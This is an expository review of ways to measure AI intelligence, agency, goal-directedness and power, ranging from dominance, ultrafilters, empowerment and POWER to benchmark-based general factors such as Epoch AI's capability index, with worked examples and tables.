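Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, agree with Chollet that human intelligence is specialized, but they think this makes it a poor reference point. They note that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. They propose aiming for a system that can learn to outperform people at any human task and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure how quickly it learns, because a checklist of skills would never end.

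Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that human brains are extremely general. They argue that a brain with enough time, memory and data could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. These positions are compatible because one is about unlimited resources and the other about realistic ones. This supports Majumdar's view that a claim about generality needs a stated budget of time and memory.

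Goldfeder and colleagues also dismiss universal measures like Legg and Hutter's as infeasible, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave almost nothing for each. They overlook that Legg and Hutter weight the environments, so a finite number of them determine almost all of the score.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own proposal still needs a way to weight tasks, because one system might learn surgery in a week and accounting in a year, while another does the reverse. To exclude useless tasks, they require tasks outside the human range to have "utility", but they don't define the term. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. The choice may be separate from their case for adaptability, but anyone who ranks systems has to make it.

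### Whether a system has a goal

The other part of relativism applies before anyone chooses tasks. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a system's "capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal", the ability that optimization power is meant to measure. It argues that we can attribute agency to a system only relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of prior decisions about four properties. A thermostat illustrates all four.

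An agent has to be an individual, with a boundary between it and its surroundings. We could draw a thermostat's boundary around just the sensor and switch, or include the heater. The choice affects how much the thermostat can achieve, because a sensor and switch can't warm a room by themselves.

The system also has to be the source of its own actions. To check this, we need a model of what causes what, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes. If the model contains only the temperature, the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat seems to turn on the heat. If we add the person who sets the dial, we might say that person turns it on instead.

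The third property is having a goal. Keeping the room at 20 degrees seems an obvious goal for a thermostat, but a broken thermostat that always gives the same setting also fits the goal of giving that setting. Abel and colleagues add that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.

Finally, an agent has to adapt its actions to what it observes. The thermostat responds to the temperature, but the rule it follows never changes. Whether this counts as adapting depends on which changes in behavior we consider relevant.

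Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possible principle comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who proposed treating a system as an agent when doing so helps predict its behavior.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's principle into a calculation. It compares two kinds of explanation for a system's behavior. A device explanation is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it.

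Physics explains a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because the desire doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A goal better explains the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, because "it wants to win" is very short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

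The calculation starts with equal probabilities for agents and devices, then updates them by Bayes' rule as the system acts. In one set of experiments, a triangle moves on a grid with four colored balloons. The possible goals are the four balloons, and the possible devices choose each move based on the previous move and the type of cell ahead. Suppose the triangle moves in a straight line through empty cells toward the red balloon, and no other goal fits this path. The table gives the probability that the triangle is an agent, using the simplest version of the formulas.

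| Steps observed | 4 goals, equal starting odds | 4 goals, 10% starting chance of an agent | 100 goals, equal starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 42% | 21% |
| 20 | 95% | 70% | 46% |
| 40 | 99% | 89% | 75% |

After ten steps, the favored explanation depends on the observer's starting odds and on how many goals the observer considers. After 40 steps, all three observers favor the agent explanation. This fits Orseau and colleagues' view that the prior's bias fades quickly as evidence comes in.

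However, the bias may never fade completely in their most general version, which includes every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. A device program can contain an interpreter that works out what an agent with a given goal would do. If the interpreter adds 20 bits, the evidence can favor agents over devices by a factor of at most about a million, however long we watch. An observer who started at a billion to one against agents would always consider a device more likely. Orseau and colleagues point out this problem and suggest a prior that also penalizes long computations.

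### Measuring goal-directedness

The test for agents gives a probability, not a strength. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure of degree. It works as follows:

1. Draw up a causal model of the situation, and mark which variables are the system's decisions and what its options are.
2. Choose a utility function as the candidate goal, or a class of utility functions if the goal is unknown.
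3. For each average utility that the system could achieve, find the most random behavior that achieves it.
4. Pick whichever of these behaviors best predicts what the system actually does, and measure how much better it predicts than a uniformly random guess.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. Predicting an 80% chance of moving toward the cheese gives the best average log-probability, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting a 50% chance for each direction gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69.

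Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the result, which avoids a problem that affected several measures of optimization power. But the random guess is a baseline that depends on how we list the options. Suppose we split "away from the cheese" into "away slowly" and "away quickly". The random guess now gives each option a third, and the mouse's score rises to 0.46, although the mouse reaches the cheese as often as before.

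The measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. With two options, a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that moves toward it 80% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and mention that a minus sign could mark avoidance. The score would still measure how well a goal predicts behavior, not how much the system can achieve.

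Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think goal-directedness scores describe the fit between a system and someone's model of it. Their most convincing argument is that the same behavior can fit both specific and general goals. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and all three goals could predict the same movements. They also point out that the method assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

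Looking inside the system may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers given the networks' weights could not predict which task each had learned. This is weak evidence, since it covers only small networks and simple classifiers. Experiments can narrow down the possible goals. For example, we could replace the cheese with yellow wax and see whether the mouse still approaches. But some finer distinction between goals will always remain untested.

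### From relative to arbitrary

The fact that several frames are possible doesn't make the choice among them arbitrary, though Abel and colleagues call it that. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who studied how scientists replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones. Carnap held that such a replacement can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. It should be simple, exact, useful for science, and close enough to the everyday concept to replace it in most cases. For example, a concept of fish that excludes whales is an improvement for zoologists, even though the word once included them.

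By this standard, a frame in which rocks try to be rocks is bad because it predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict. Carnap's criteria are less helpful for choosing between two sensible sets of tasks. Giving environment A a weight of 1/2 may be just as satisfactory as giving it 1/3, even though the change reverses the ranking of X and Y.

Velocity is also relative, but it doesn't cause this problem. If a passenger walks forward at 1 meter per second in a train moving at 30, their speed relative to the ground is 31. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert any passenger's velocity by adding 30, and because the same amount is added for everyone, the conversion never changes which of two passengers is moving forward faster.

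We can convert a system's average score exactly from one task distribution to another only if we know its score on every task. X scores 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B, so we can calculate its average under any weights. We couldn't do this from an average alone. With equal weights, X averages 0.55, the same as a system that scores 0.55 in both environments. If A's weight falls to a quarter, X's average drops to 0.38 while the other system's stays at 0.55. The measure of goal-directedness has the same limitation. The mouse that pursues the cheese and the one that avoids it both score 0.19 with two options, but with three options they score 0.46 and 0.04.

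A weaker rule works when two distributions are similar. Majumdar measures the distance between them as the largest difference in the probability they give any set of tasks. If the distance is d and scores run from 0 to 1, switching distributions changes a system's average by at most d, and one system's lead over another by at most 2d. Lowering A's weight from a half to a third gives a distance of 1/6, so a lead of more than 1/3 would survive the change. X's lead was only 0.05, and it disappeared.

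This rule doesn't help when two tests share no tasks. Their distance is then 1, the maximum, even if every task in one has a near-copy in the other. Majumdar mentions another distance that is smaller when the tasks are alike, but someone first has to define how alike two tasks are. That distance also limits the change in scores only if systems perform similarly on similar tasks. Researchers would have to test this by measurement, and it might be true for some systems but not others.

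## What can be compared without any weighting

One system dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one. System Z from the earlier example dominates X and Y, so it ranks above both under any weights.

If two systems have different scores and neither dominates the other, each scores higher than the other in at least one environment. A measurer can then rank either one first by giving enough weight to an environment where it scores higher, as with X and Y. Dominance therefore covers exactly the comparisons on which all weightings agree.

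Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, so it is only a partial order. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives the example of a wealthy person who is housebound and a poor one who can travel. Each has an advantage that the other lacks. Longer lists of environments leave more pairs unranked. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better in each environment, one of them would lead in both of two environments half the time, but in all of ten only once in 512 times. Real scores aren't independent like this, so dominance may be more common among real systems.

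People who can narrow down the weights without fixing them can make more comparisons. X leads Y whenever A's weight is above 4/9, so everyone who gives A at least half the weight agrees that X is better. This assumes less than a single prior does, but it still assumes something about the weights.

### Why no policy dominates another everywhere

Dominance seems most attractive over all computable environments, since nobody would then have to choose a list. But Leike and Hutter prove that no policy dominates any other in this set. Suppose someone claims that policy P dominates policy Q, and that neither policy randomizes. We can refute the claim as follows:

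1. If P and Q always acted alike, they would tie in every environment. So there must be some history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions.
2. We build an environment that replays the observations and rewards of this history. Both policies act identically until the end of it, so they earn the same.
3. If the next action is the one Q chooses, the environment pays 1 forever. After any other action, it pays 0 forever.
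4. Q scores higher than P in this environment, so P doesn't dominate Q.

The environment is computable even if no computer could run Q, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. The difference in scores can also be large. If the policies first differ in the eleventh cycle and the discount factor is 0.95, the rewards from that cycle on make up about 60% of the total weight, so Q leads by about 0.6.

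The same construction shows that every policy, even "do nothing", is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Hutter's 2002 proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy. Excluding very complicated environments doesn't change this, because the environments in the proof need only a finite number of internal states.

### Comparisons within a smaller set

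A shorter list of environments can restore some comparisons. In the game of guessing the number of heads from two coins, we can compare three players who each always make the same guess with one who adapts. The adaptive player's scores are illustrative and allow for a few early mistakes.

| Policy | Fair coins | Heads 90% of the time | Tails 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
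| Always guess 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Always guess 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Adapt | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the set contains only the first two games, the other three policies all dominate "always guess 0". Adding the third game removes these comparisons, because "always guess 0" is the best policy when the coins favor tails. The measurer's choice of games therefore determines which policies can be compared.

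The adaptive player does not dominate any other player in the full table, although almost anyone would prefer it. It loses to each fixed guess by 0.01 in that guess's best game, and even a loss that small rules out dominance. If we treated differences of up to 0.02 as ties, the adaptive player would dominate all three, but someone would have to choose that tolerance.

### Environments as voters

One agent dominates another only if it does at least as well in every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) instead treats each environment as a vote for the agent that earns more total reward there, however small the margin, so an agent can win overall despite losing in some environments. Alexander defends ignoring the margin by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that its rewards are 10,000 times larger.

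Majority voting can produce circular rankings. Suppose three agents finish in the order P, Q, R in one environment, Q, R, P in a second and R, P, Q in a third. P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P, each by two votes to one. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this problem is hard to avoid. With a finite number of voters and at least three candidates, any method that always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two must make one voter a dictator.

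Here, a dictator would be a single environment that settles every comparison between agents. Alexander shows that this is a bad test because, for any agent, there is another that ignores everything it observes, replays the first agent's actions from that environment, and earns the same reward there.

With infinitely many voters, there are methods without a dictator, as Kirman and Sondermann showed in 1972. These methods use an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which sets of environments are winning blocs:

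- The empty set is not a winning bloc.
- A winning bloc still wins if we add more environments to it.
- The environments that two winning blocs have in common also form a winning bloc.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a winning bloc.

P ranks above Q if the environments where P earns more than Q form a winning bloc. The third condition prevents circular rankings. If P beats Q throughout one winning bloc and Q beats R throughout another, then P beats R wherever the two blocs overlap, and that overlap is also a winning bloc. Together, the conditions guarantee that any two agents are ranked or tied. To avoid a dictator, the ultrafilter must be "free", meaning that no single environment is a winning bloc.

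An ultrafilter gives a complete ranking without numerical weights, but it is in effect a weighting that assigns either 1 or 0 to every set of environments. If P earns more in all the even-numbered environments and Q earns more in all the odd-numbered ones, which of them ranks higher depends on the choice of free ultrafilter. Alexander acknowledges that different choices can reverse a ranking, and describes the ultrafilter as a "catch-all parameter" that can absorb choices about risk and the timing of rewards.

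The all-or-nothing weights also have odd consequences. Suppose a team uses a chess specialist in some environments and a Go specialist in all the others, and the first observation reveals which to use. The team always ties with one of the two specialists, however well it divides the work between them. Under a free ultrafilter, no finite set of environments is a winning bloc, so no finite number of test results can settle a comparison. Nobody could apply the method, because free ultrafilters provably exist but it is also provably impossible to exhibit one.

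### Empowerment

Another way to avoid weighting goals is to leave them out. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. This is a kind of preparedness. As Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment*, most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

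To calculate empowerment, we measure how many bits of information the resulting state gives, on average, about the agent's actions. This number depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment is the highest value that any set of action probabilities can produce. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, here the channel from actions to later states. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that if the agent can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states, its empowerment is log₂ N bits.

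Empowerment doesn't require choosing a weighting over actions, because it uses whichever weighting makes the result carry the most information about the action taken. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent takes them all equally often, the result carries less than 0.1 bits of information, which suggests that the agent has almost no choice. Its empowerment is 1 bit, reached when the one unusual action gets half of the probability. Adding more duplicate actions wouldn't change this figure.

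However, empowerment still depends on other choices. Suppose two robots can each move one square or stay put at every step. One starts in the center of a three-by-three-square room, and the other in the middle of a long east-west corridor.

| Steps | Squares within reach in the room | Empowerment | Squares within reach in the corridor | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |
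| 2 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| 4 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| 8 | 9 | 3.17 bits | 17 | 4.09 bits |

The robot in the room leads over two steps and trails over eight, so the ranking depends on the time span. It also depends on how we describe the states. If we record only each robot's east-west position, the room has three distinguishable positions. After two steps, the robot in the room has 1.58 bits and the one in the corridor still has 2.32. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit by including a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state count.

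The calculation also needs a model of what each action does. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. A robot that doesn't know about a door in its room has more objective than subjective empowerment.

A more serious limitation for measuring optimization power is that objective empowerment describes the agent's situation, not its skill. Two chess programs in the same position against the same opponent have the same legal moves, so their objective empowerment is identical even if one always wins and the other always loses.

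### Influence that serves no goal

An agent can have a lot of influence over things that don't matter to it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, illustrate this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot assistant can offer the person one of two interfaces:

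- **A board of seven switches that affect none of the goals.** At each step, the person can flip one switch or do nothing. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, or 9 bits of empowerment.
- **Controls that achieve the goals.** The person can achieve any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all. That makes 13 possible sequences, or about 3.70 bits.

An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. Adding more switches would make its preference even stronger.

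This example is designed to make empowerment fail, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. They ranked the states by empowerment and by how reliably a person could achieve each possible goal. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures agreed on about four in five pairs of states. These conditions favored agreement because every outcome was a possible goal, so no influence could be useless. A measure based on achieving goals avoids the problem of the switches, but someone has to list the goals and decide how much each one counts.

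### Averaging over reward functions

POWER, the measure in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, makes that weighting explicit by starting with a probability distribution over reward functions. For each reward function, we find the highest average reward an agent could earn from a given state, with later rewards discounted. We leave out the starting state's reward, which the agent can't control, and then average the results over the distribution.

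Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, so its POWER is the average, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its POWER would be 0.9.

This matches the intuition that more options mean more power, but the result depends on the distribution. If we give all the probability to a reward function that gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the maximum POWER. The paper therefore considers every version of a distribution that we can make by swapping rewards between states. The state with two options has more POWER than the dead end in at least as many versions as it has less. This result is about the structure of the environment, but it counts every version equally.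 The paper acknowledges that some versions may be more likely than others in practice, for example because designers try to choose good reward functions.

### Four requirements for a measure of power

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares these measures directly. Its subject is an AI adviser that can influence a person only through messages, and it sets four requirements for a measure of power in this setting:

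1. The measure doesn't use a probability distribution over reward functions.
2. It measures steering and not luck.
3. The adviser's power is zero if its messages have no effect, and equals that of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
4. The measure can express a loss of power as a single number, namely how much less the person can now attain.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| POWER | Fails the first two requirements |
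| Empowerment | Meets the first two but fails the fourth |
| Dominance | Meets every requirement that it can express, but leaves many pairs unranked |

POWER fails the second requirement because it gives a high score to a state where rewards are high whatever the agent does, even though the agent isn't steering anything. Empowerment fails the fourth because we can't tell from a 2-bit loss what the person can no longer achieve, as the example of the switches shows.

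The paper ends up measuring the adviser's power by the deviation from a default described earlier, and the person's power by what the person can still guarantee. Both measures meet the first two requirements. The adviser's also meets the third, and the person's also meets the fourth.

The first requirement is weaker than being prior-free in the sense used here, because it excludes only distributions over reward functions. Empowerment meets this requirement but still needs a time span and a description of states. The adviser's measure also meets it but needs a default, which is "still a commitment" in the paper's words. According to the paper, the default can in principle be observed when the adviser is first deployed, but a person's unaided skills may later fade with disuse.

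The paper also uses dominance to compare situations. One situation is at least as powerful as another if an agent can do at least as well from it under every utility function. Taken literally, this can't rank two different starting states, because a utility function that rewards only being in one of them always favors starting there. But it can compare the same state under different levels of the adviser's influence. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, more influence never increases what the person can guarantee. This holds for every utility function, so it doesn't require weighting the person's possible goals.

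### Worst-case scores

Worst-case scores, or guarantees, also allow comparison without averaging. The worst scores of X, Y and Z are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, so Z ranks first, Y second and X third. Unlike dominance, this method gives every pair a ranking or a tie.

But the scale of the rewards now matters. If environment A gave only a quarter as much reward for the same performance, X's score there would fall from 0.9 to 0.225 and Y's from 0.4 to 0.1. X's worst score would still be 0.2, while Y's would fall to 0.1, so X would rank above Y. Rescaling an environment's rewards can change the ranking much as changing its weight would. Dominance doesn't have this problem because it only compares scores within the same environment.

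The set of environments matters even more. If we allow every computable environment, one of them gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a worst-case score of 0, so we can't use the measure to tell policies apart.

We could restrict the measure to environments in which some policy can earn the maximum reward in every cycle. But for any policy that doesn't randomize, these include a heaven-and-hell environment that punishes its first action, so all such policies, including AIXI, still score 0. An agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin has at least an even chance of choosing correctly in the first cycle, and with a discount factor of 0.95 its worst-case score is just under 0.05. The measure therefore ranks coin tossing above every policy that doesn't randomize.

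A worst case is more informative when the measurer limits what can go wrong. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives an example in which a person earns 1 in each round by doing a task they value and 0 by doing an easier one. If the person follows the adviser 30% of the time, the worst adviser can divert them in 30% of rounds, so the person can guarantee an average of only 0.7. The guarantee stays at 0.7 even if the actual adviser is benevolent and always recommends the valued task. It would be lower if the measurer also allowed for an adviser that could lock the person out of the office.

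## The case for a common factor in test scores

Systems X and Y were hard to rank because each did well where the other did badly. Real AI systems may rarely differ like this. If systems that do better on some tasks usually do better on most others, almost any reasonable weighting of the tasks will rank them in nearly the same order.

Test scores can't share a common factor across all computable environments, since Leike and Hutter proved that a policy that beats another in one environment loses to it in a different one. But they could share one across the tasks people care about, and psychologists have studied the same idea in humans for more than a century.

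### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that human ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Spearman explained this pattern by proposing that all the tests partly measure the same thing, general intelligence, or g.

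In Spearman's model, each test score has a part that comes from g and a part specific to the test. When we average the scores from many tests, the specific parts mostly cancel out and g remains. Spearman concluded that it hardly matters which tests we use to estimate g, as long as they correlate equally strongly with it. He called this the "indifference of the indicator".

We can calculate how much the choice of tests matters. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at r, and we rescale each test to give its scores a variance of 1. We then split the tests into two sets of k and add up each person's scores in each set.

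1. The variance of each total is k + k(k − 1)r. The tests contribute 1 each, and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different tests contributes r.
2. The covariance between the totals is k²r, because each of the k tests in one set correlates at r with each of the k tests in the other.
3. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). It is the same for averages as for totals.

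The table shows the results for sets of ten tests. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between single tests | Correlation between averages of ten | Pairs of people in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 68% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 0.73 | 0.96 | 91% |

Using two separate sets of tests changes the weights drastically, since every test that counts in one average has zero weight in the other. Yet when r is 0.6, the two averages still correlate at 0.94. Human tests show a similar pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites evidence that independently built test batteries give g-factors that correlate above 0.95.

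However, even with a correlation of 0.94, two measurers would order about one pair in nine differently, mostly pairs with similar scores. High agreement also requires spreading the weight over many tests. If one measurer used a single test and another averaged ten others, their results would correlate at only 0.75 when r is 0.6. Hibbard's rigged machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment, so it would lose most of the benefit of averaging.

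### Putting different tests on one scale

Simple averages don't work well for AI models, because few models have scores on the same tests. Old benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are too easy for new models, and new benchmarks are too hard for old ones. Schools face the same problem when students take different exams. Item response theory addresses it by estimating test-takers' ability and question difficulty together. A student who gets half of a hard exam right can then receive a higher ability estimate than one who gets most of an easy exam right.

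Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)).

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is the benchmark's slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

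The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty on a capability scale where recent models score well above 100. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more capability points to raise its benchmark score from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, which uses Chollet's grid puzzles and has a slope of 0.21, it needs only about 13.

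Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. An old model took only the easy one, a new model took only the hard one, and both scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one. On the S-shaped curve, these scores put the third model's capability 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 4 units more difficult than the easy one, so the new model is 4 units more capable than the old one.

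Ho and colleagues fitted their equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which cover fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because those give too little overlap.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks made little difference to the estimates.

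### What the validation found

The fitted equation reproduced most benchmark scores fairly well. It accounted for 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. This is a fairly weak test because the equation was fitted to those same scores.

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the model can complete with a given success rate. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measurements and tested it on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. Combining benchmarks therefore seems to help, although newer models do better on both measures,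 which would produce a strong relationship anyway.

The estimated rate of progress did not depend much on the choice of benchmarks. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also checked whether developers were tuning their models to well-known tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers had reported results for than on other benchmarks. The difference is roughly a fifth of a year's progress and was not statistically significant.

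Some of the equation's predictions were clearly wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

Even if the fit were perfect, someone would still have to choose the tests. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves in effect doubles its weight, although none of the questions or answers change. Weight shifted in the same way earlier, when a measurer listed two versions of environment B separately.

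### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and estimates every other model's score relative to theirs.

The current version uses Bayesian statistics, so each model gets a range of plausible scores. The method has priors in the ordinary Bayesian sense, but the ones for capability and difficulty are wide and flat, so they probably matter little when a model has many results. The choice of benchmarks matters more. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy, according to its *FAQ*.

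In Epoch AI's scores from December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 153 and GPT-5.2 with 152. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 126. New results can shift these scores slightly, even for old models.

Under the equation, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150. A model with an ECI of 155 should score about 60% if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and about 74% if it has ARC-AGI's.

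Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

The order of the top models is often uncertain. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro's 90% interval was 151.5 to 158.4, and GPT-5.2's was 149 to 157. The index can clearly separate models that are 20 points apart, but the data may not be enough to tell which of two close models is ahead.

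### How much one factor explains

Researchers check whether one number is enough by finding the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, this sum captures a share of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. That share is 8% for 12 unrelated tests and 81% for 12 tests that correlate at 0.79.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found almost exactly this pattern in a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard. The 12 tests, which included academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work, had an average correlation of 0.79. Other researchers have found similarly dominant factors across six areas of creativity (*AGC-Bench*, 2026) and across ten widely used benchmarks (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026).

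| Source | Models | Tests | Variance that one factor explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

These shares are higher than the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as typical for human tests, but they depend on which tests and models the researchers include. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the more varied data behind an earlier version of the ECI, where the first factor explains only about half the variance.

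The second factor in that analysis, which is borderline significant, separates models that are good at tasks on a computer from those that are better at vision and advanced mathematics. Five Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 scored lowest, so the author named it "Claudiness". People who care mainly about computer tasks could therefore reasonably disagree with people who care mainly about mathematics about how to rank Claude and GPT models.

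Epoch AI's correlations let us estimate how much such a disagreement matters. The median correlation between benchmarks is 0.79 within a category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between categories. Suppose one measurer averages ten benchmarks from one category and another averages ten from a different category. If we adapt the earlier formula by putting the correlation between categories in the numerator and the one within categories in the denominator, the two averages correlate at 10 × 0.68 / (1 + 9 × 0.79), or about 0.84. Adding more benchmarks from the same two categories could not raise this above 0.68/0.79, or about 0.86. So Spearman's indifference holds much better for two mixed sets of tests than for two specialized ones.

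Zhu also tested whether a single index misses anything useful. He held out each of four benchmarks of economically valuable work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the held-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The extra factors improved predictions from linear methods but not from methods that use decision trees. One number therefore captures most, but perhaps not quite all, of the predictable differences on these benchmarks.

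### Why the scores rise together

Much of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models far apart in time rank similarly on almost any benchmark. Its time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would score higher on nearly every test, but that is little evidence of whether two models from the same month would rank the same way on different tests.

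Researchers can remove part of this effect statistically. When Zhu fitted three factors to the July 2026 data, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests share. After he adjusted every score for the model's release date, that figure fell to 59.6%. The change is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of 33 percentage points to a rise of 5.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, made a similar adjustment for model size, which lowered the average correlation between 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. A drop of that size would lower the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of ten tests only from 0.95 to 0.90. In these data, then, differences in model size don't fully explain the common factor.

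Adjusting for date or size also removes real differences in ability, since newer and bigger models are usually more capable. The unadjusted figures are right for comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026, while the adjusted figures are more relevant to choosing between two competing models released in the same month.

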